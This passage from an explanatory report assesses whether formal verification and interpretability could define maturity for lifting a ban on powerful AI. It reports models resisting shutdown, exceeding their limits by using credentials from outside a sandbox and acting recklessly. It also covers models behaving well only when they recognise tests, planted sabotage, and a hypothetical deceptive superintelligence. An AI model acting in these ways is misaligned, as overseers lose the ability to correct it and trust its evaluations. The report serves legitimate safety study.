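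Interpretability can help with such proofs. Gross and colleagues tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using very small transformers that pick the largest number in a list. The simplest way to prove how often such a model is right is to run it on every list, but with numbers from 0 to 63 there are about 17 million lists of four numbers and about 10³⁶ lists of twenty. If researchers know the model works by giving most attention to the largest number and copying it, they can instead check how much more attention the larger number gets in each of the 4,096 possible pairs, then combine the results into a guarantee that covers all the lists.

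The researchers wrote proofs that used varying amounts of understanding of the model, and found preliminary evidence that more understanding makes proofs shorter. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a program that takes the model's weights and a proposed explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum for the model's performance. A faithful explanation gives a higher minimum with less calculation. For tiny models, this provides the kind of measure of understanding that Hubinger could not find in 2023. But it guarantees only average performance, and his standard would need to cover the worst case.

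The main obstacle was what the researchers call "compounding structureless errors". Trained weights contain small irregularities that no explanation accounts for. A proof must allow for all of them pushing towards the wrong answer at once, and these allowances add up much as ranges widen with depth. The models had a single layer and lacked components that language models rely on heavily. *Evaluating Explanations* lists later work using the method by Wu and colleagues in 2024 and by Jaburi and colleagues in 2025. Gross and colleagues suggest that estimates for the typical case might scale better than worst-case allowances. This could well work, but the result would no longer be a proof.

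### What verified software used to cost

For the ordinary software around an AI, the classic example of formal verification is the 2009 proof of seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs may do). *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), puts the work at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or about 340 lines per person per year. At that rate, a million-line program would take about 2,900 person-years. ARIA notes that proof effort has scaled poorly with size, so the true figure would probably be higher. CompCert, a verified compiler, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof.

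In a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real vehicles, one of them a manned helicopter. But verification was so expensive that only small and unusually important programs could justify it.

### Verified code written by AI

AI has since taken over much of this labour. The benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues contains 12,504 formal specifications, about half of them new, and asks a language model to write both a program and its proof. Success depended strongly on the language:

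| Language | Specifications | Solved by existing models in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Verus, for programs in Rust | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

Dafny leaves most of the proof steps to an automatic solver, whereas Lean usually needs them written out, which probably explains part of the gap. The problems also differ between languages, so the success rates are not directly comparable. On the easier task of proving an existing Dafny program correct, success rose from 68 to 96 per cent in a year, so the failure rate fell by a factor of eight.

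These rates apply to separate, mostly small problems. If a program had 100 functions and an AI had a 96 per cent chance of proving each one, it would prove all of them in one attempt less than 2 per cent of the time. But the checker identifies the failed proofs, so the AI can retry them. The harder cases are functions whose proofs depend on one another, and specifications that no program can meet.

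By May 2026 the reported figures were much higher. Logical Intelligence (2026), which sells verification software, announced that its agent Aleph had solved 94 per cent of VeriSoftBench, a test that uses real-world software, against 69 per cent for the next best system it listed. It also claimed 100 per cent on Verina, another test of verified code, and said that Verina's creators had confirmed the score. The other figures are the company's own. Both tests are public, so high scores may partly reflect familiarity with the problems.

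In November 2026, Google DeepMind researchers gave a stronger demonstration by using AI agents to verify the core encryption code of the messaging app Signal. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), people and AI models first translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. The agents then produced more than six million lines of Lean in a four-week project. As a check, the researchers put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code, and both times the system proved that the faulty version was insecure.

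The proof also closes one of the gaps where Kobeissi and others found bugs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, the agents worked from the compiled program, the instructions that an Arm processor executes. An error introduced by the compiler would therefore have shown up. This approach made the proof longer, since about 5.3 million of the lines connect the machine instructions to the formal model of the processor.

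The agents still referred 1 per cent of the codebase to people for review. If that means 1 per cent of the Lean code, it comes to some 65,000 lines, about seven times the length of seL4. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, says that the work covered parts of the protocol, not the whole app. It adds that earlier verification by the Signal Foundation had made the work faster and that Google did not disclose the cost. In November 2025 Tegmark had said that his own group was verifying Signal and would produce the first formally verified messaging app. A year later DeepMind had verified only the app's cryptographic core.

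Attackers could still get into a fully verified system by other means. ARIA limits its claim to "pure cyber" attacks, which work only by sending data to a machine, and cites estimates that these cause 30 to 40 per cent of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. Most of the rest comes from methods such as deceiving staff or tampering with suppliers, which a hostile AI could also use.

### Theorems in mathematics

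AI provers have improved most in mathematics. PutnamBench consists of 672 formal problems from an American university competition. Logical Intelligence states that the best systems solved less than 2 per cent of them in the summer of 2025, and that Aleph had solved 668 by May 2026. According to Metz in *Cyber Defence*, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that a new system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, in less than a week.

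Provers improve quickly partly because the checker supplies the training signal. An AI writes a proof in Lean, Lean accepts or rejects it, and training reinforces whatever led to acceptance. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, lead author of the guaranteed safe AI framework, says that this signal is much harder to exploit than ordinary software tests, because the program has to be right in all cases. A model trained on tests can learn to pass only those tests.

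The same skill makes it easier to prove claims about software, because Lean treats both these and mathematical claims as theorems. But in mathematics the problem is already stated. The Navier–Stokes problem, for example, had a precise statement long before anyone could solve it, whereas a developer who wants to verify a program has to write the statement first. Metz makes this point about the start-ups that now sell AI verification, and adds that designers cannot foresee everything that will happen once people use their software.

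If AI reduces only the labour of proving that a program meets its specifications, the total cannot fall below the labour of writing and reviewing those specifications. Suppose, for illustration, that specifications had taken a fifth of the 27 person-years for seL4. Eliminating the labour of proof would then have cut the total to 5.4 person-years, at most a fivefold reduction. For a property such as "this system will not help anyone to cause a pandemic", specification could take almost all the labour.

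### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public attempt to extend proof from software to AI that acts in the world is ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which has a budget of £59 million. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), written by the programme's director at the time, set out the original plan. Advanced AI models would help experts build a mathematical model of some part of the world, such as an electricity grid. The AI models would then train a controller for it and search for a proof that the risk of harm stayed below a stated limit. A "gatekeeper" would let the controller act only under the conditions the proof covered. The programme's three parts covered tools, machine learning and applications.

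Dalrymple also expected the programme to change politics. In a simple model of rival states, he asked when each would agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until the world could defend itself against rogue AI. He concluded that agreement becomes rational if the research takes less than about 15 years and the guaranteed systems earn more than about 5 per cent of what unrestricted AI would earn. He thought people then expected 30 years and 3 per cent, and hoped a successful programme would move those expectations to 13 years and 6 per cent. The agreement comes close to a release condition, since states would lift the restriction when proven systems had made the world safe enough.

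The plan changed within two years. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part, which would have given £18 million to a single organisation. Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, so companies would probably soon develop the necessary skills without ARIA's help. ARIA also dropped the second stage of its work on applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved its assumption that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had argued against Dickson in defence of proofs about the physical world, became director.

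In May 2026, Ammann published a new plan in *Safeguarded AI*. The £18 million now pays for tools that let large numbers of AI agents write and check formal models and proofs. She writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, and that the programme will work on making society more resilient instead. She cites the speed of AI and the state of politics, and does not argue that the original method failed. Someone who favours a ban could answer that it would supply the time and agreement she found lacking.

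The applications budget includes £20 million for three to six teams that will build verified security software and one team that will attack it. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks of building, one of attack and one of review. ARIA is funding the attackers because a specification may be incomplete or an assumption may fail in use. In December 2026, ARIA was still inviting applications from builders and said it would name the first successful teams in the coming months (*Safeguarded AI*). The programme ends in late 2027.

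The cancelled stage would have informed the debate about proof as a release condition by testing whether anyone could write adequate world models for systems such as energy networks, where critics expect the approach to fail. Some of the first-stage work survives. One team, for example, interviewed more than 80 specialists in drug supply chains and built models of how those chains operate. But ARIA's main demonstrations will now concern software.

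Ammann also concedes that a direct proof about a neural network that controls a power grid may not be feasible. Her alternative is a "neural certificate", a function learned by an AI that gives every state of the system a number. A verifier confirms that the number falls at each step, like the height of a ball rolling into a bowl, which shows that the system settles down safely. The 2026 competition included networks of this kind with two to six inputs and up to 4,000 weights, so the method works today on systems about as complex as a simple flying robot.

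### Whether AI provers change the curve

Sceptics and supporters of formal verification extrapolate from different evidence. Dickson based a 2024 forecast on the labour experts had already put into modelling the physical world. Tegmark points to the rise in the success rate for verifying Dafny programs from 68 to 96 per cent, and expects such figures to keep rising.

On software, events since 2024 favour Tegmark. DeepMind took four weeks to do the kind of work that used to take experts years. An authority that required proofs for the encryption, access controls and harnesses around an AI could expect developers to meet much of that requirement. Dickson can accept all of this, because his objection concerns models of the physical world, and neither the software results nor the mathematical ones test it.

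There is little evidence that neural network verification has moved onto a new scaling curve. Some comes from Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months by directing an AI coding agent. It settled 3,108 questions, 56 fewer than the winner, so AI can help produce a verifier nearly as good as one that specialists refined over many years. But Vibecheck uses the same basic techniques as its rivals. Even if those techniques ran faster, the limits they compute would still loosen, and the number of cases could still double with each split.

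Tegmark would say that this does not matter, because he wants to replace networks with verified code. That plan needs evidence that what a powerful network has learned can be written as code. In the 2025 and 2026 results, AI wrote programs and proofs from supplied specifications, which is a different skill. The most direct evidence is still Michaud and colleagues' extraction of programs from small networks. Nobody has reported doing the same for a network that can hold a conversation.

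## How far interpretability has scaled

Replacing a powerful network with verified code would require working out what the network has learned. Researchers can now identify many of the concepts a commercial language model uses, but they can explain only a small part of how it computes its answers. Attempts to fully explain some networks with only a few hundred weights have so far failed.

### Commercial models up to 2025

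Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to find 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so these features would represent at most about 3 per cent of them. Several features can be variants of one concept, which would make the share smaller.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) used circuit tracing to follow how features combine in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, when it reasons in several steps or plans a rhyme. The researchers reported that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Understanding even a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort, and the resulting diagram captured only a fraction of the computation. At three hours each, 100,000 prompts would take one person about 150 years of full-time work, and about three-quarters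 would still lack a satisfying explanation.

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. As the team recounts in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it expected a classifier built from a few readable features to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe. On practical tasks, such as spotting harmful requests, that expectation proved largely wrong. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from a model.

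The team concluded that autoencoders are good for discovering things nobody thought to look for, such as a model's hidden goal or its internal record of which people and places it has information about. For known dangers, it recommended collecting labelled examples and using a simpler method. It cut back its work on autoencoders because the results did not justify the field's investment in them.

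The team also regretted how it had measured progress. For months it had tried to reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active features, and some new designs improved the score. But nobody could say how a given error affected the tool's usefulness, or how small the error had to be. A regulator who made a maximum reconstruction error the condition for releasing a model would have the same problem.

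### Google DeepMind's change of course

In July 2025 Nanda told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that the most ambitious version of his field was probably dead. He had previously expected a low chance of an enormous benefit, and now expected a high chance of a medium-sized one. At the end of November his team announced that it had given up complete reverse engineering for what it calls pragmatic interpretability. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued that researchers should test their methods on measurable tasks with a clear connection to safety.

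His main example came from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to zero, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers took two contrasting prompts and calculated the difference between the activations they produced, which gave them a direction associated with being tested. They then subtracted this direction from the model's activations while it took the tests:

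h′ = h − αd.

Here h is the original list of activations, d is the direction and α sets how much of it to remove. With the direction subtracted, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. Autoencoders did no better than this simple method, which the researchers could use without understanding most of the model. They had to consider whether the subtraction itself had caused some of the misbehaviour, a difficulty that DeepMind's team regards as central to such experiments.

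Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behaviour without looking inside it. When a model resisted being shut down, Nanda's team read its written reasoning and found that it was trying to finish its assigned maths problems. After the researchers told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more, it stopped resisting. The team now recommends starting with the simplest method and adding complexity only when that fails.

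Its other reasons concern the models themselves, which have begun to show behaviour worth studying, such as recognising tests and exploiting loopholes. Most existing techniques don't work well on this behaviour. A model that works as an agent writes long chains of reasoning, uses tools and reacts to what they return, so an explanation of one step covers little of what it does. When researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts may compensate, which makes the first part look less important than it was. The rebuilding error of autoencoders shows no sign of going away, and networks designed to be readable still need too much compute at the scale of leading models.

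One reply, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, argues that if interpretability has to beat methods that use fewer resources on a task, the research that survives will be whatever improves the score, not whatever produces understanding. This is a serious objection when deciding whether to release a model, because the decision has to cover faults for which nobody has devised a task. DeepMind's team recognises the risk and gives the example of a lie detector that catches only a model that openly states its intention to lie, which could do perfectly on a benchmark and miss strategic deception.

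The team's change of direction is weaker evidence against complete reverse engineering than it may appear, because the team is working to a deadline that a long ban would relax. It wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and it gives particular weight to the possibility that AGI arrives within two to five. But the team says it would want frequent feedback from measurable tasks even if AGI were 20 years away, because it doubts that research makes steady progress without such feedback.

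### Networks small enough to explain completely

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, continues to pursue complete explanations. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, each trained on a simple task. The largest network that ARC's researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 weights. They have put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 weights but have not succeeded.

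The networks they have studied longest read a list of numbers and must point to the second-largest. With only two numbers, x₀ and x₁, this means pointing to the smaller. ARC found a network of two units that does it perfectly:

1. After reading x₀, the units hold max(0, x₀) and max(0, −x₀).
2. After reading x₁, they hold max(0, x₁ − x₀) and max(0, x₀ − x₁).
3. The score for the first position is the first unit minus the second, which equals x₁ − x₀. The score for the second position is x₀ − x₁.

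If the numbers are 3 and then 5, the scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly points to the 3. The trained version's 10 weights follow a similar pattern but are slightly uneven, and it errs about once in 13,000 attempts. ARC's researchers calculated this error rate from the weights alone. Estimating it by running the network on random inputs would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

ARC uses such calculations to define full understanding. An explanation should predict how well the network performs by reasoning from its structure, and ARC adds up how surprising the facts were that the researchers had to check. A fact with an even chance of being false adds one bit of surprise. For the 10-weight network, the signs and sizes of the weights added 14 bits, four comparisons added 4, and two near-equalities, each accurate to about one part in 2,048, added 22, for a total of 40 bits. ARC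 calls an explanation complete if this total is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that went into choosing the network. This rule excludes explanations that list every case, because the number of cases grows exponentially with depth.

The network with 432 weights has 16 units, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC's researchers identified what five of the units do. One approximately tracks the largest number before the latest one, and others hold the largest number with one entry left out. Most of the other 11 have dense connections that the researchers could not work out, and small errors in the researchers' approximations grew as they moved to more complex units.

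ARC has therefore set an easier target, which is to calculate the network's accuracy as precisely as random sampling can with the same amount of computing. Sampling is hard to beat because testing this network on 10,000 random lists takes only about 29 million multiplications, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second, and typically gives the network's accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on most of its larger networks. In the August talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described networks with dozens to hundreds of weights as remarkably hard to interpret fully.

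A model with a trillion weights is about 31 billion times as large as the biggest network that ARC thinks it understands. ARC's researchers regard explaining the networks in their collection as practically a prerequisite for explaining a language model completely, because language models can easily perform the same tasks. The audit of Sonnet 4.5 suggests that an examiner looking for one kind of danger might need much less than a complete explanation.

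ARC's work also offers some support for Tegmark's plan to replace networks with code. Its researchers built a network by hand that gets the ten-number task right 99 per cent of the time. This is better than the trained network they cannot explain, although the handmade network has 22 units instead of 16. People may therefore be able to replace a network without understanding it, provided that they already know how to do the task.

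### Words the model does not write

In July 2026 Anthropic published a method for reading concepts that a model is using but has not written down. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the "Jacobian lens", which finds a direction in the activations for every word in the model's vocabulary. Adding a little of that direction makes the model more likely to use the word at some later point. The researchers calculate how a small change in one layer's activations affects the final layer, and average the result over 1,000 prompts:

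J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h.

They then score every word by applying J to the activations h, followed by the model's last step, which converts final activations into word scores. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt. Once the researchers have J for a layer, reading an activation takes one matrix multiplication and that last step, which is far less work than tracing a circuit by hand.

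The words at the top of the list often name an intermediate step. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), one prompt asks how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appears in the list, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. They did the same with "France" and "China", and the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency changed to match.

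Anthropic uses the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25 at a time, can reproduce. The J-space never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variation in activations. In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of an item in some category and name it, and swapped in another item's representation. Swapping only the J-space part, typically 6 to 7 per cent of a concept's variation, moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers on 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the rest did so on only 5 per cent. The share of variation a component accounts for is therefore a poor measure of its importance to a particular question.

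Models also do much of their processing outside the J-space. When researchers suppressed the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude was reading a Spanish passage, it identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, using its knowledge of the language without the part that the lens reads.

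This suggests that the method would be better at revealing plans than habits. Scheming takes several steps of reasoning, which probably pass through the J-space. A model that had inserted a certain flaw into code throughout its training might do so as automatically as Claude writes Spanish. Anthropic did find "secretly" and "fraud" in the J-space of a model it had trained to write sabotaged code, even on ordinary requests where the output looked unremarkable. But it planted only one fault, so the result does not establish how often habits leave such traces.

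Developers can also change what the lens shows. Anthropic trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Words such as "honest" then appeared in its J-space during uninterrupted work, and its behaviour improved. Suppressing those words removed most of the improvement, so in this case the reading and the behaviour had changed together. But a developer whose licence depended on the reading would have reason to train the model only to show those words, the practice Amodei warned against.

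### What it contributed to release decisions

Anthropic reports its checks on new models in system cards, documents about a model's abilities and risks. In much of the interpretability work they describe, Anthropic has investigated whether a model behaves well because it recognises a test. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, it reports suppressing activations related to this recognition during automated audits, tests of deception and flattery, a test of biological knowledge, and scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave as an agent. It also compared the model's internals with those of another version.

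The next model, Opus 4.7, rarely mentioned in its output that it might be under test, doing so in fewer than 1 per cent of the transcripts in Anthropic's baseline audit, according to All Things How. But suppressing its internal signs of recognising a test increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in earlier models. Anthropic said this needed more work and released the model without fully resolving it.

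| Model | What researchers looked for inside | What they found | Weight in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Recognition of tests | Misbehaviour rose from 0 to about 8 per cent once they suppressed it | Corrected a misleading perfect score |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | Recognition of tests | Suppressing it increased deception more than in earlier models | Anthropic released the model with the question partly open |
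| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Signs that the model recognises reckless actions as wrong | Such signs were present while it took those actions | One part of an assessment that rested largely on behaviour |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | Interpretability was one of four sources of evidence | The model expressed suspicion of tests more than other recent Claude models | Anthropic rated the risk as low |

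The right response to Mythos 5's recklessness depends on its cause. If a model deletes files because it has misunderstood its permissions, clearer instructions may help. Anthropic reports that its interpretability analyses suggest instead that the model sometimes acts recklessly to achieve a user's goal while representing the action as a transgression. As with other readings of activations, there is no ground truth to confirm this one.

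Incidents had a clearer effect on Anthropic's overall risk rating. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The rating was still "low" three weeks later in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

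Test results for the newest model are hard to interpret without looking inside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to confine the model. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of them, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. The drop could reflect a great improvement in conduct, or it could reflect the model's awareness of being tested. Mythos 5.2 suspected more often than other recent Claude models that it was being evaluated, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Repeating the scenarios while suppressing the activations linked to that suspicion would help to separate the two explanations.

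*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, questions whether Anthropic's methods support all the card's conclusions. It argues that monitoring a model's written reasoning misses whatever the model does not write, and that Anthropic underestimates how often its models recognise tests. It also objects that the AI evaluators come largely from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. Better interpretability could answer the first two objections, but the third would still apply if an AI system interpreted the activations of a model from its own family.

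### Why the gap may persist

Each method still leaves much unexplained. Circuit tracing failed to give satisfying insight into about three-quarters of prompts, autoencoders rebuild activations imperfectly, and the J-space omits at least nine-tenths of the variation. Wiblin summarises Nanda's more modest hope as picking up 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time, which would be useful alongside other safeguards. No published result comes close to showing that researchers can do this for a leading model.

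Researchers' findings also depend on their method. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares its lens with the older "tuned lens", which is trained to predict the model's final output from each layer. On the same prompts, the tuned lens tends to show the answer without the intermediate steps that the new lens shows. An examiner who had only the tuned lens might conclude that there were no intermediate steps. The new lens also has more directions than the activations have dimensions, so researchers can divide an activation into words in many ways, and their limit of 25 is partly a choice. The lens covers only words that are single items in the model's vocabulary, and its readings in roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

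Researchers can also misinterpret experiments in which they change a model to test an explanation. Nanda described to Wiblin how a group led by David Bau had altered a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then gave train directions to Rome, as if the researchers had replaced the fact. Later work suggested that they might instead have added a much stronger association on top of the old one. When someone mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the altered model could answer "Rome". The original experiment revealed something about how the model uses facts, but it did not show that the old fact was gone. Someone who suppressed a dangerous ability could likewise wrongly conclude that they had removed it.

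*J-Space* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's July paper, remarks that researchers have repeatedly announced in recent years that they can read a language model's mind. The July study mostly used Sonnet 4.5, along with Opus 4.6, but by then Anthropic had already released Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that AI had made AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. At that rate, a year's progress takes a little over six months, and interpretability would have to speed up by as much to avoid falling further behind.

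### Why it may close

The same acceleration could help interpretability. Language models already label features, and DeepMind's team reports that agents can now carry out some investigations. If agents could cut circuit tracing from three hours per prompt to three minutes of human checking, 100,000 prompts would take two and a half years instead of 150. The agents would also need to raise the share of prompts that the method explains.

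AI provers can use Lean to check their work, but nobody has an equivalent for claims about what a network represents. ARC's target comes closer, because a computer can compare the accuracy an explanation predicts with the accuracy the network achieves. An agent could try many explanations and keep those that predict best. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director, who came back to lead this work, calls it an ambitious bet on the core difficulties of alignment and is excited about its chances. Success on small networks would not ensure that the method worked on large ones, but it would give researchers a score that is harder to raise with explanations that merely sound plausible.

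Tools also take less work to use than before. Anthropic has released code for the Jacobian lens, which needs no labelled examples of deception. An examiner can apply it to a new model after averaging over 1,000 prompts. Researchers can therefore repeat an analysis on each new model, even if the detailed study takes months.

Larger models may be easier to read in some respects. When Anthropic told models to think about a concept while copying unrelated text, the concept appeared in the lens more often in larger models. But the experiment measured how well a model can control what appears in its J-space. Models told to ignore a concept suppressed it only partly, which is reassuring for now. If larger models also became better at keeping concepts out, they would be harder to read when they had something to hide.

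### The 2027 goal

Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. By late 2026 its researchers had shown that interpretability can detect some serious problems that behavioural tests miss. They had corrected a perfect score, found signs that a model recognised its own reckless acts as wrong, and seen traces of malice in a model trained to sabotage code. Anthropic has arguably met the looser goal of making interpretability a regular part of its audits.

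Interpretability is still far from the goal of reliably detecting most of a model's problems. Agents that read descriptions of activations still missed a planted objective in most runs. Nobody knows how many problems a released model has, so nobody can tell whether a method has found most of them. Researchers who studied whether models recognize tests already knew what to look for, but the goal also covers problems that nobody has thought of.

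"By 2027" could mean the start or end of the year. Anthropic had not reached the goal in late 2026, and reaching it within another year would require much faster progress than published results show. Automated research could speed progress up that much, but this is hard to count on because there is no dependable way to check its findings.

Amodei's longer-term bet, on reliable diagnosis by some point between 2030 and 2035, is still undecided. ARC's difficulties with a 432-weight network are weaker evidence against it than they seem, because diagnosing a fault does not require a complete explanation. Low detection rates in audits are stronger evidence, because audits test the ability he is betting on.

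## How maturity could be measured and who would judge it

If a government promised to end a ban once interpretability or formal verification had matured, it would have to define maturity. It would need a way to measure maturity, a threshold, and someone to judge whether developers had reached it. Anthropic would also have to define maturity to assess its 2027 goal.

### How much behaviour an explanation reproduces

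Researchers could measure how much of a model's behaviour their explanation accounts for. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced the test that Hubinger criticised for giving only average-case evidence. Researchers replace the network's internal values on one input with values from other inputs wherever the explanation treats them as interchangeable. The usual score is the share of "loss" recovered, where loss is a measure of error:

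score = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model).

L_model is the network's ordinary loss, L_scrubbed is its loss after the swaps, and L_shuffled is its loss when researchers pair its answers with the wrong inputs. If these losses are 1, 2 and 5, the score is 3/4, or 75 per cent.

A poor explanation can still score well. Redwood tried the method on a small network that judges whether a string of brackets is balanced. One explanation recovered 72 per cent of the loss, which left the scrubbed network with a loss of 1.22. Only 26 per cent of the strings were balanced, so always answering "26 per cent likely" would have given a loss of 0.57. The scrubbed network did worse than that, but the explanation scored well because the shuffled baseline, in which a confident network's answers are matched to the wrong strings, has a far higher loss.

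Hubinger's main objection is that the method accepts a useless explanation. Suppose someone claims that every part of the model matters for every task and depends on the whole input. This claim allows swaps only with an identical input, so nothing changes and the score is 100 per cent. *Causal scrubbing* acknowledges in its appendix that researchers prefer more specific explanations, but does not define "specific". Redwood has since experimented with using an algorithm to search for explanations that leave out whatever does not matter, which partly answers Hubinger. ARC's limit on the length of an explanation would also exclude the useless one, so a regulator would need to set both a minimum score and a maximum length.

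Errors can also cancel out. If the swaps lower the loss from 0.5 to 0.3 on half the inputs and raise it from 0.5 to 0.7 on the other half, the average loss is unchanged and a wrong explanation scores 100 per cent. A high score from a short explanation would therefore be good evidence that researchers know which parts of a model produce its ordinary behaviour, but little evidence about rare inputs.

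### Predicting what the model will do

Another test of understanding is whether developers can predict a model's behaviour before they see it. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner proposed a release condition based on this idea in *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?* (2023). The government would write new prompts, such as "In the year 2042, humans finally", and the developers would have to predict the probability that the model gives to each possible next word. They could not run the model, and they could use other AI systems only if they could predict those systems equally well. Their average error over hundreds of prompts would have to stay below a fixed limit.

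Turner did not settle on a formula for the error. A standard choice is

D = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + …,

where the p's are the model's probabilities and the q's are the developer's predictions. If the model gives three words probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent and the developer predicts 40, 40 and 20, D is about 0.025. A perfect prediction scores zero. If the developer gave a probability of 0.7 per cent to a word that the model was certain to choose, D would be about 5. A mistake that bad on one prompt in 1,000 would raise the average only from 0.025 to 0.03. Turner suggested giving more weight to important prompts, such as those that try to turn the model into an agent, which would help if the government knew which prompts were important.

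He wanted the test partly because it would set a "resumption point". A 30-year cap on computation seemed arbitrary to him because nobody knows how long it will take to solve alignment. He also accepted that his test might be too strict. He thought even a language model with two layers and 6.3 million weights was probably out of reach without serious effort, and suggested the government might allow larger errors at first and tighten the limit later.

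Hubinger replied that passing the test might require no understanding of the model. He imagined a deceptive superintelligence that predicts web text almost perfectly because doing so serves its hidden aim. Anyone good at predicting web text could predict this model fairly well until it saw a chance to act on that aim. Turner agreed in June 2023 that passing should not be sufficient for release, and dropped that claim. He then favoured a ban on powerful models, probably indefinite, with prediction as one test among many. In March 2024 he withdrew his endorsement altogether because he had stopped believing in deceptive alignment. That reason concerns the danger, so it leaves open how well the test would measure understanding.

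Turner's readers suggested ways to cheat on the test. A developer could train a model to be simple and predictable unless the prompt contained a secret string, much as Volkswagen's cars ran cleanly only when they detected an emissions test. One reader also noted that a developer could pass by correctly predicting that a model will do harm. Turner proposed a version that would measure interpretability directly and be harder to pass with knowledge of web text alone. Developers would predict what happens after someone switches off parts of the network or copies in activations from another prompt.

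Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, suggests assessing how well developers understand a model by having them predict evaluation results before running the evaluations. The score would have to account for how easy the predictions are. If a developer correctly predicts 90 of 100 results, but copying the previous model's results would have got 88 right, the developer's understanding has contributed very little.

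Success at prediction may not carry over to new situations. Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, compares deep learning with physics, where the same gravity makes objects fall on Earth and keeps the Moon in orbit. Researchers have found regularities in deep learning too, such as the tendency of more computation to improve performance, but he thinks most predictions based on them hold only in closely related settings. A developer who perfectly predicted a model's behaviour on a government's prompts would therefore have weak grounds for predicting what it would do with power that no earlier model had held.

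### What a clean result is worth

Planted faults give a more direct measure, because researchers know which models contain them. They can then calculate a method's detection rate (how often it flags a model with a fault) and its false alarm rate (how often it flags a harmless one). An authority can use both rates to work out how much a clean result should reassure it.

Suppose that one model in ten has a concealed harmful aim, and that a method detects 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. Among 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and the method catches 90 of them and misses 10. Of the 900 harmless models, it flags 45 and clears 855. A cleared model is therefore dangerous with a probability of

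10 / (10 + 855) ≈ 1.2 per cent.

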